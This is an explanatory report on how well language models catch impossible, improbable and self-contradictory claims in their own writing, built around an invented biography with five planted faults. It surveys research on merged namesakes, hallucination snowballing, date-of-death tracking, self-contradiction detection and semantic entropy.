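# Whether language models catch impossible and self-contradictory claims in their own writing

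## The kinds of error and the ways a model can check its own text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Many of the errors are ordinary, such as a wrong date or a book credited to the wrong author. Others are stranger because a reader can spot them without a reference book. A model may write that a woman held office two years after her death, or that her mother lived to an age no human being has reached. Since at least 2023, researchers have asked whether a model can catch errors in its own text without search or any other outside information. They usually call this intrinsic self-correction, and the first half of it, judging the text, can be called self-checking. How well it works depends a good deal on the kind of error.

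### How a model writes

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. The loop continues until the model produces a special marker that ends the reply. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

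Always choosing the most likely word would produce the same dull text every time. Most systems therefore choose each word at random, weighted by its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Because the choice is random, the same request made twice can produce two different biographies of the same woman.

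Training affects which words the model is likely to write, so facts do get into the text. But no step in generating the text checks a finished sentence against a record of facts or deletes a word. Once the model has written "born in Leeds", that phrase becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and the model can correct it only by writing more words ("or rather, York").

A model starts from a text called the prompt. In a chat product, this usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the software silently adds before the user's text. The conversation follows, divided into user turns for the person's messages and model turns for the replies. Each time the user writes again, the model receives the whole conversation as input, including its own earlier replies. OpenAI (2025), in a version of its Model Spec that it has since updated, notes that the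 application sets the labels on these turns and that developers can send "assistant" messages the model never produced. An experimenter can therefore put a faulty biography in a model turn, as if the model had written it. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it, so an error that the model catches there never reaches the reader.

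### Five faults in one biography

Here is an invented biography with five things wrong with it.

> Elsa Marlow, an only child, was born in Leeds in 1931 and grew up with her brother. She took her doctorate in 1944, was ambassador to Peru from 1958 to 1963, and died in 1961. Her mother died aged 190.

Suppose that she was in fact born in York.

| In the biography | Kind of fault | What a checker must know |
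|---|---|---|
| An only child with a brother | Contradiction, by the meaning of the words | What "only child" means |
| In office until 1963, dead in 1961 | Contradiction, given a fact about people | That the dead hold no office |
| A mother who died aged 190 | Impossible claim | How long humans live |
| A doctorate at about 13 | Improbable claim | When people take doctorates, and that there are rare exceptions |
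| Born in Leeds | Plausible falsehood | Where this one woman was born |

Computer scientists were sorting contradictions into types long before modern chatbots existed. In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning explained that, on a strict definition, two statements contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. They preferred a looser definition, which requires only that the two are extremely unlikely to be true together. The looser definition covers a text that calls someone an only child and also mentions their brother. The brother could be a stepbrother, but hardly any reader would assume that.

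De Marneffe and colleagues also separated easy contradictions from hard ones. Contradictions based on opposite words, negation or clashing numbers were easy for the software of 2008, which could often detect them without processing the meaning of the whole sentence. Those that depended on subtle wording or facts about the world were hard. In one of their examples, police defuse some rockets in one sentence and 100 people are injured in the other. Seeing the conflict requires knowing that a defused rocket does not go off.

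The Elsa Marlow example, like the rocket example, depends on world knowledge. The text never gives two dates for one event, so the years conflict only if the reader adds that ambassadors are alive. The statements must also concern the same person. If the model has merged two women called Elsa Marlow, each statement may be true of one of them. Contradictions that depend on world knowledge are a minority in ordinary text. They made up 13% of the 131 contradictory pairs that the 2008 study collected from news, Wikipedia and other real sources, while contradictions that depend on numbers made up 29%.

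The mother's age is wrong even without another statement to contradict it. The longest well-documented life, according to Guinness World Records' *Oldest person ever*, is Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years and 164 days. Someone may yet outlive her by a little, but 190 is more than 67 years beyond her record. The dates also show that the age is wrong. To have died at 190 by 2026, the mother must have been born by 1836, so she would have been at least in her mid-nineties when Elsa was born.

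The doctorate is different, because something like it has happened. Guinness World Records' *Youngest doctorate* lists Karl Witte as the record holder, with a doctorate from Giessen in 1814 at the age of 13 years and 283 days. Elsa would have beaten his record unless she was born early in 1931 and received her degree late in 1944. Guinness adds that the modern PhD was still taking shape in Witte's day, which makes a case from 1944 even harder to believe. These are good reasons to look the claim up but not to delete it, since a checker that deletes every doctorate at 13 will also delete Witte's.

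Only someone who knows about this particular woman can tell that Leeds is wrong, whereas spotting the other four faults takes only the meanings of words and general facts about people. A model that has never seen the name Elsa Marlow could still question all four. The three worst (the brother, the posthumous embassy and the age of 190) are glaring errors, which an ordinary reader can spot without looking anything up.

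The usual classifications do not make this distinction. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) divides *hallucination*, the field's term for false or unfounded output, into factual errors, failures to follow the user's request, and logical inconsistencies. Under that scheme, Leeds and the 190-year-old mother are both factual errors. *HAD* (2025) has a finer taxonomy of eleven categories, and its heading for internal inconsistency covers contradictions, flawed reasoning and badly structured text. A detection score for "factual errors" can therefore average together obvious mistakes and ones that take archival research to find.

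### Detection, correction and how to score them

Correcting an error often takes more knowledge than detecting it. General facts about human lifespans are enough to reject the claim that the mother died at 190, but a model that doesn't know her real age at death can only cut the sentence or mark it as doubtful. With the embassy, at least one of the dates must be wrong, and the text does not show which. Keeping one of two contradictory statements and dropping the other is also unsafe, because both may be false. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) found that both sentences were false in 63.1% of the contradictions they examined from the ChatGPT of the time. Their repair step removes the conflicting detail and keeps the rest of the sentence.

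A model that detects more of its errors does not necessarily correct more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the two abilities separately on school mathematics, using models that were already old. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised just 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an error without detecting it because going through each step again amounts to solving the problem a second time, and the second attempt may come out right. However, Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%.

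Judging a checker takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of errors it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound statements it flags. Suppose a checker gives each of ten sentences a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags anything above 0.5. Four sentences are wrong, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Six are sound, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The checker flags two of the four errors, a hit rate of 50%, and one of the six sound sentences, a false-alarm rate of 17%.

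Many papers report a single figure instead. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, which is the share of flags that are right (here two out of three, or 67%). The formula is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57, or 57%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the 0.5 cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound sentence. Four errors and six sound sentences make 24 pairs, and the error scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

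An F1 score is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, or at least the proportion of errors in the test. A checker that flagged all ten sentences would have a hit rate of 100%, a precision of 40% and, again, an F1 of 57%.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged its own answers. It got 75.5% of the questions right, and it approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. As an error check, this amounts to a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In a thousand such answers, the model would catch about 78 errors, miss about 167 and wrongly reject about 15 right answers. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a new one, but only roughly a third of the changed answers were right.

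This model therefore judged its own answers far too leniently, at least on trivia. Most wrong trivia answers are like the Leeds error in that nothing in the text reveals them, so the 32% is a poor guide to how the same model would judge a claim that a woman is 190 years old.

### Ways of checking

A model can check its text while it is still writing. It may check a date in its reasoning before the reply begins, or stop partway through the reply to correct what it has just written. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) studies corrections made within a single reply.

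A model can also check its text afterwards, in the same conversation, when someone asks it to. The request can be simple, like Li's: "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors." *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists several more elaborate routines. In Self-Refine, the model repeatedly criticises its draft and rewrites it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions about its draft and then answers them. For Elsa Marlow, a useful question might be whether she was alive in 1963.

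Another option is to give the text to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees the text but not the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Review in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original session and 21.7% for two in a row. The fresh session did clearly better than the repeated review, but its lead over the single review could easily be due to chance. Song reported a larger advantage in the paper's first version, but it shrank when more runs were averaged in. All these scores are low, and because the errors were planted, they measure how well a model finds errors it did not make itself.

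A model can also write several drafts and compare them, on the assumption that made-up details will vary more between drafts than facts the model learned in training.

All of these are self-checking. A model gets outside help when a search engine, a database, a person or a different model supplies something it did not have. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates the two because an improvement that came from outside feedback does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone. Some methods are hard to classify. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) lists Reflexion in both categories. *Single-Utterance Self-Correction* counts debates between several model instances as outside feedback, even though the debaters may be copies of one model. This report counts checking by a fresh copy as self-checking, because the copy has the same training as the writer and so,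 presumably, the same gaps. Extra training in self-correction, which *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* treats as a separate category, may make a model a better checker, but the model still uses only its own resources when it checks.

Outside help also has limits, since it requires a tool suited to the claim. A calculator can't check whether someone was born in Leeds, but there is no real substitute for outside help with a claim like that. If the birthplace is Leeds in one draft and York in another, the disagreement is a reason for doubt, but someone still has to find the birth record.

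## How an impossible biography gets written

A model can write an impossible biography by combining facts about two people with the same name. Suppose there were two Elsa Marlows, a chemist who died in 1961 and a diplomat who was ambassador to Peru until 1963. If a model combines the chemist's date of death with the diplomat's career, its biography will have Marlow serving as ambassador for two years after she died, even though each statement is true of one of the two women.

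### Merged namesakes

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tried to provoke this error. They built a dataset called AmbigBio from 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name had 4.6 Wikipedia entries on average. For each name, a search program fetched the five best-matching 100-word passages, often from several people's pages. The model then had to write a biography of "the person" from those passages alone. The passages kept their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the prompt often contained what the model needed to tell the people apart.

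The five models were two sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna, Tulu 2 and an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, all long out of date now. The smaller Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is the swimmer's, but the man who died in 1970 was a different Dick Hanley, from American football.

Checking such a paragraph one statement at a time does not expose the mistake. FActScore, a widely used measure of accuracy in long texts, works in exactly that way. A program splits the text into short statements called atomic facts and looks for support for each one in a source such as Wikipedia. If A is the set of facts and C is the source, then

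FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A.

Here |A| is the number of facts, and the square bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore the share of facts with support. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person. For each group Aᵢ, the scorer then finds the one real person whose page, Cᵢ, fits best, and ignores every other page:

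D-FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a], summed over every group i and every fact a in Aᵢ.

Suppose both Elsa Marlows have Wikipedia pages, and a model writes, "Elsa Marlow was born in 1931, took a doctorate in chemistry in 1955, was ambassador to Peru from 1958 to 1963 and died in 1961." Three of these four facts are true of the chemist and one is true of the diplomat, so Wikipedia supports all four and the FActScore is 4/4, or 100%. But a reader would think the sentence was about one woman, so D-FActScore puts all four facts in one group. The chemist's page fits that group best and supports three of the facts, so the D-FActScore is 3/4, or 75%. If the model had written that "a different Elsa Marlow" was the ambassador, there would be two groups, each with its own page, and both scores would be 100%.

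Three human annotators scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

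The gap of 8 to 16 points that Chiang and Lee report applies to Llama and Tulu but not to ChatGPT. When the passages covered several people, ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each. Llama wrote what looked like a single biography but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama also scored higher than Tulu on FActScore, apparently because it copied more sentences from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore. A Llama with 70 billion parameters did barely better than the smaller one, reaching 86.4% compared with 86.0% in automatic scoring of all 500 names. The automatic scoring was too lenient. On the 100 Llama biographies that people had also scored, the gap was 8.9 points by automatic scoring and 16.4 by human scoring.

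Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answers its own questions about a draft, can miss contradictions for the same reason FActScore does, because it checks claims separately. If one Elsa Marlow died in 1961 and another was ambassador to Peru until 1963, the correct answer to both "Did Elsa Marlow die in 1961?" and "Was Elsa Marlow ambassador to Peru until 1963?" is yes. The check catches the contradiction only if a single question covers both dates.

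Even then, many merged lives would pass, because nothing about them is impossible. The composite Dick Hanley died in his thirties, which is possible. A biography of John Hemming combined three men: a historian of the Incas born in 1935, a pupil of Clapham Grammar School and an Oxford physics graduate. It reads well, and has a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%. A merger becomes an obvious error only when the details clash, as they do in Elsa's case, and D-FActScore doesn't measure that. If the diplomat had left Peru in 1960, the score would still be 75%.

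Nobody seems to have published the same count for the models of 2026, but names still seem to cause trouble. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of names the researchers had made up. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), researchers extracted facts from models and had people check whether entries with the same name belonged together. One example involves two women of the Gonzaga family who lived a century apart.

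In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 current models about 4,685 people and things, and gave each person's role and field so that models would be less likely to confuse them with someone else. A fluent biography of the wrong person and the reply "unknown" both scored zero, so the scores don't show how often models mixed people up. They do show that models remember little about people who are accomplished but not famous. On average, only about 12% of the models could give a specific, correct fact about a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

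The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 because of a merger of this kind. *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (The Globe and Mail, 2025) reports that Google's AI search summary blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name. The summary falsely attributed convictions for sexual assault and internet luring to MacIsaac, and the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, called off his show. The First Nation later apologised, and Google changed the results, but for a time a search combining his name with a town linked to the other man still returned the false conviction. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he dropped the case in July, before any court had tested his claims. The false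 summary was plausible, so general knowledge about musicians would not have exposed it.

A model can also give a person traits that are common among similar people. In May 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, examined an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. It gave his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* a made-up name, credited him with a part in *Jaws* and called him British, although he was born and raised in Los Angeles. Marcus suggests that words for entertainers often appear near the word "British" in the training text, so "British actor" is a likely continuation even for an American. This fits how models choose words, but it is his interpretation of one example, and he did not test it.

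### Building on an early mistake

Once a model has called Shearer British, a London childhood is a more natural continuation than a Los Angeles one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using three sets of 500 yes/no questions on whether a number is prime, whether a US state ever had a senator from a given university, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They expected the questions to be too hard to answer in one step, and designed them so that a wrong answer would need a false but easily checked justification.

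GPT-4 and ChatGPT nevertheless opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% and 98.40% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.87% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 answered that New Hampshire had indeed had a senator from the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. In a new session, it correctly gave Hale's college as Bowdoin. It also denied that 9,677 is prime, on the ground that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.)

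Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false justifications when shown them in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. Zhang and colleagues infer that much of the false material came from fitting the opening word rather than from a lack of knowledge. Training teaches a model to continue a text consistently, and after "Yes" a consistent continuation names a senator.

The inference is reasonable, but the percentages probably overstate how well the models recognize their own errors. Every justification contained something false, so, as in Li's test, there is no false-alarm rate to compare them with. The checking questions were also much easier than the original ones, because a model only had to recall where one named senator studied, not search through every senator a state has had.

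A pull towards consistency should make a false biography coherent. If the model has written that Elsa was born in Leeds, it will tend to give her a school in Leeds, and nothing will look odd. The biography becomes impossible only when a consistent continuation conflicts with a fact about the world. Suppose the model writes that Elsa's mother was born in 1801, when the right year is 1901, and that she died in 1991. The age that fits those dates is 190, which is longer than any human has lived. The subtraction is correct, so a model that only checks whether its numbers agree will find nothing wrong.

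How often this happens is unknown. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also occurs in open-ended writing, but they tested only questions with one right answer. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" greatly reduced the errors, to none on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Many current models reason before they reply without being told to, so a hasty "Yes" is less of a danger than it was in 2023. But mistakes can also snowball within the reasoning. In the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, an early mistake led to further false claims about 95% of the time. A biography also has no single answer for the model to work out before it starts writing.

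### Uncertain dates of death

The impossible claim about Elsa's embassy might involve only one woman. A model that has learned only roughly when she died could easily write 1961 instead of 1964, and then give the correct dates for her time in Peru.

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep track of when a person died. They had four models role-play each of 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked questions such as who the 41st US president was, or who was president in a given year up to 30 years before or after the character's death. A model that stays in character should answer questions about the years before the death and decline to answer those about the years after it.

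The study uses three measures:

- The abstention rate is the share of replies that refuse or state that the character could not know.
- The answer rate is the share of replies that give an answer.
- Conditional accuracy is the share of right answers among the replies that do not abstain.

The first two percentages can add up to more than 100%, because a reply can count toward both. When a model playing Marie Curie was asked about the 46th president, it replied that she didn't know, had her ask her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, and then reported that it was Joe Biden.

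For questions about the years after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. Llama still gave an answer in 93.8% of cases. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano abstained less than 3% of the time. Claude abstained more often around the year of death, but the rate rose gradually, with no jump at the year itself. Playing a role also made some models worse at dates. Llama answered every question about presidents correctly when it spoke as itself and 92% of them in character. On yes/no questions about when works of art came out, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6% in character.

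The low abstention rates are weaker evidence of confusion than they seem, because the prompt told the models to output only the answers, which discourages replies like "I died in 1934". Bai and colleagues also accept that some users would want a character who can talk about the present. A model playing a dead person already sets aside the fact that the dead can't speak, and it is debatable which other facts about death it should keep.

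Bai and colleagues used probes to find out what information the models had encoded. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. If the probe can predict from those numbers whether a person is dead, the model has encoded that fact in some form. For Llama, the probe was right nearly 100% of the time when the researchers asked the model for information about the person, but only about 85% of the time when they told it to be that person.

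The year of death was less clear even outside the role. Bai and colleagues trained further probes to tell whether a character was dead or alive in a particular year, and these were less accurate the closer that year was to the death. This fits the gradual rise in abstentions. It doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated way, but direct questions gave similar results. Outside the role, Llama always correctly said whether someone was dead, but it got the year of death right only about 91% of the time, compared with 84% in the role. These were well-known people, and its recall would presumably be worse for someone like Elsa Marlow.

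Bai and colleagues then put the year of death into the prompt and told the model to compare it with the year in the question. On questions about years after the character's death, Llama's abstention rate rose by 75.5 percentage points, to about 94%, and Gemma's rose by 66.1 points. So these models could mostly make the comparison when they had the date and an instruction to use it. The prompt supplied both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more. Conditional accuracy also fell by a further 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma.

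Gary Marcus asked GPT-5 for a list of Canadian prime ministers with photographs and dates, and the model's thinking mode switched on automatically. According to his *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, the resulting image had William Lyon Mackenzie King dying before he was born, included Jean Chrétien twice, and showed Kim Campbell as a man called "Kim Camphe". The garbled name suggests that some of the errors came from drawing text inside an image, so the image is poor evidence of what the model would have written in prose.

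Marcus takes the King error as a sign that language models have no working model of time or biology. Bai and colleagues' results suggest a less complete failure. Llama made no mistakes about who was dead when asked directly, and did less well only when role-playing.

### Lives that are wrong but possible

Finding out how often a generated life story goes wrong, and how, requires comparing a long one with its subject's records. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, did this with a book about herself. It had 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year, averaging about 543 words. OpenAI models had drafted them in 2025 from a template, two sample entries containing facts about her, and a quotation for each day. The models did not have her records, so any new anecdote was almost certainly invented.

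An AI auditor compared the main scene of each entry with her two memoirs, her published writing and other sources. It confirmed 12 of the 366 scenes. In 227 entries, the scene was invented but the setting was real, such as the company where she had worked. Another 108 had no link to the records, and the remaining 19 contradicted them. Renze reports that 354 entries, or 96.7%, failed verification.

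The audit showed only 19 entries, or 5.2%, to be wrong. A scene can be real without appearing in anyone's records, so the 96.7% figure doesn't measure how many are false. The auditor was also a language model, and Renze herself ruled on just four points. Two other AI raters each checked a sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the auditor at least 95% of the time on whether a scene had support, but much less often on the kind of failure. The book covers one life, so the rates may not hold for anyone else's.

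The contradicted entries give Renze children she doesn't have, voyages across oceans she never sailed and chemotherapy that was not part of her treatment. One confirmed entry describes a car accident she had as a teenager, but several other entries refer to an accident in adulthood that never happened. The same false details recurred in different months, so a search for disagreement between entries might have missed them. All of these things happen to people, so a checker with only general knowledge would have had no reason to question the children or the voyages.

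Newer models did no better with the same instructions. In August 2026 Renze had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write new entries for 60 of the days, and AI raters could confirm none of the scenes from either model. She then gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records and told it to use only what they supported and to admit when it didn't know. The raters confirmed only 10 of the 60 scenes. Part of the problem may have been the search, which chose six short excerpts for each day by matching words in the day's quotation. For an entry about patience, it could easily have chosen six passages that mention patience but contain no story.

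## Contradictions within a text and between repeated drafts

When two statements can't both be true, at least one of them is false, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the person described. If one entry in Renze's synthetic memoir had said she had two children and another had said she was childless, any attentive reader would have known that something was wrong. Often the reader doesn't need general knowledge either. Someone who had never heard of Peru or ambassadors could still object to a text that listed two birthplaces for Elsa Marlow.

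Models miss many contradictions in their own writing, even though these ought to be the easiest errors for them to catch. This is partly because each of the conflicting statements may look fine alone, so finding the contradiction requires comparing them, and a text has far more pairs of statements than individual statements.

### Counting the pairs

A text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of statements. A biography with 40 statements has 780 pairs, and one with 80 has 3,160, about four times as many. If only one of the 780 pairs conflicts, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of the other 779 will raise about eight false alarms.

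Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. Suppose a text states that Elsa was born in 1931, that she married in 1949 and that she was 20 when she married. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, since a woman born in 1931 turned 20 in 1951. A text with forty statements has 9,880 groups of three to check.

This example also requires simple date arithmetic, but that is probably not the main obstacle. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could identify anachronisms that depended on a single date, and the model was right 95.0% to 99.8% of the time. Its mistakes included rejecting photographs of the US presidents Taylor and Fillmore as anachronistic, though both lived late enough to be photographed. So a model that can compare two dates well may still fail to notice that two dates in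 a long text need comparing.

### Making a model contradict itself

Mündler and colleagues got round the search by creating the pairs themselves and showing the model one at a time. In their demonstration, they asked ChatGPT about Thomas Chapais, a Canadian historian, and it wrote that he was born in Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec. Their method then went through the text sentence by sentence, in three steps:

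1. A small program reduces the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and removes the object, which leaves "He", "was born in" and a blank. The model receives the text that came before the sentence and writes a new sentence to fill the blank. This time ChatGPT wrote Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, which is also in Quebec.
2. The model reads both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other and then concludes with yes or no. ChatGPT replied that they gave different birthplaces.
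3. If the answer is yes, the model edits out the conflict. ChatGPT changed the sentence to "He was born in Quebec."

The method repeats this three times and then deletes any sentence that still conflicts with its new version.

The original text named only one birthplace, so a reader could not have seen a contradiction. The conflict was with a sentence that ChatGPT wrote only because the method prompted it to. The method therefore tests how stable each claim is, rather than whether two sentences in a finished text conflict. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't handle contradictions between different places in a text. Like Chain-of-Verification, it would miss the conflict between Elsa's death in 1961 and her embassy until 1963 if the model repeated each date.

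The main test used 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, written by four models from 2023. The method produced at least one contradicting sentence for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the four. ChatGPT detected contradictions across the four models' texts with an F1 of about 80%. On its own text, it caught 83.2% of the contradictions, 84.2% of its flags were right, and the edits removed 89.5% of the contradictions. GPT-4 was worse at detecting contradictions in its own text, with an F1 of 75.3%. Its contradictions were also subtler, but ChatGPT reached 79.9% on the same text.

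The share of contradictions ChatGPT caught in its own text depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the prompt asked for a bare yes or no, it caught only 65.4%, with almost the same precision. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step within a single reply, it caught even fewer, 54.2%, apparently because having to give explicit steps often led it into faulty reasoning.

The edits also remove information. The edited Chapais text shrank from eleven sentences to six and no longer mentioned his Senate seat, his judgeship or any dates. Some of the removed information may be true, because the new sentence can be the false one. Vicuna correctly wrote that the television series *Black Mirror* began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. In its second sentence, it wrote that the series started on Netflix, and the edit removed the mention of Channel 4.

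A claim can also pass the check and still be false. The paper reports that ChatGPT's edited texts kept 100.8% of their informative content, but it counts a sentence as informative if no contradiction was found, so false claims that the model repeats are included. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description did, though this came to only about four cents in 2023. The method can, however, raise doubts about claims that a search can't settle. Annotators found nothing online to resolve 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

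### Comparing several drafts

Two versions of a sentence may agree by luck, and more versions make that less likely. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), GPT-3 wrote 238 biographies and then 20 further drafts of each. A checker, which could be GPT-3 itself or ChatGPT, compared each sentence of the original with every draft. The score for a sentence is

S = (1/N) × Σ xₙ, summed over the N drafts,

where xₙ is 0 if draft n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the checker gives no clear answer. If 14 of 20 drafts fail to support Elsa's birth in Leeds and the other six support it, the sentence scores 0.7. The researchers compared such scores with human labels for 1,908 sentences.

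A draft can fail to support a sentence without contradicting it, by not mentioning the matter. A true but minor detail that the model includes in only a few drafts can therefore look as suspicious as an invented one.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this problem by asking the model the same question several times and sorting the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" count as one answer. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5 sorted answers given by other models.

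Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the version that needs only the answers, not the model's internal probabilities, it is

SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C), summed over every group C,

where p(C) is the share of the answers in group C. Suppose a model answers the question of where Elsa was born eight times, with four answers for Leeds, two for York and two for Hull. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and

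SE = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The entropy is 0 if all eight answers are the same and 3 bits if all eight are different. The higher the entropy, the more likely the model is making up its answer.

The measure had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats a change of wording as a change of answer, averaged 0.691. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These were put in separate groups, which made a correct answer look made up.

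Farquhar and colleagues had to split biographies into separate claims before checking them, since drafts about the same person may cover different topics, such as family or career. They extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. Disagreement among these answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

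### Errors that never vary

If all eight answers had been Leeds, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for eight answers of York, where Elsa was born. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for a third divided by a half, read "a third" as 3, and repeatedly answered 6 instead of two-thirds.

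Such errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, asked LLaMA3-8B each question ten times, and for about 12% of its wrong answers all ten replies were identical. They then trained the model to vary its replies more, which raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on that question set from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which every sample agreed were wrong. A low temperature reduces variety and makes these errors more common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found more of these confident errors in a Mistral model at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

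In other cases, a few more attempts would probably expose the mistake. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the probabilities that nine Qwen and Llama models assigned to possible answers at the point where each model settled on one. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the right one had a probability of at least 0.2. At a probability of 0.2, ten independent attempts would all miss the right answer about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), compared with 51% for three attempts, the number used for the GPT-4 biographies.

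Comparing drafts does not test whether a claim is possible. If Elsa's mother dies at 190 in every draft, the agreement counts in the claim's favour. The check flags her age only if it differs between drafts, just as it would flag an uncertain but possible age of 87.

### Contradictions in long texts

The tests on long texts are closer to the original problem because both contradictory statements appear in the text. But they usually have a model check text that a person or another model wrote, so they measure a skill required for self-checking rather than self-checking itself.

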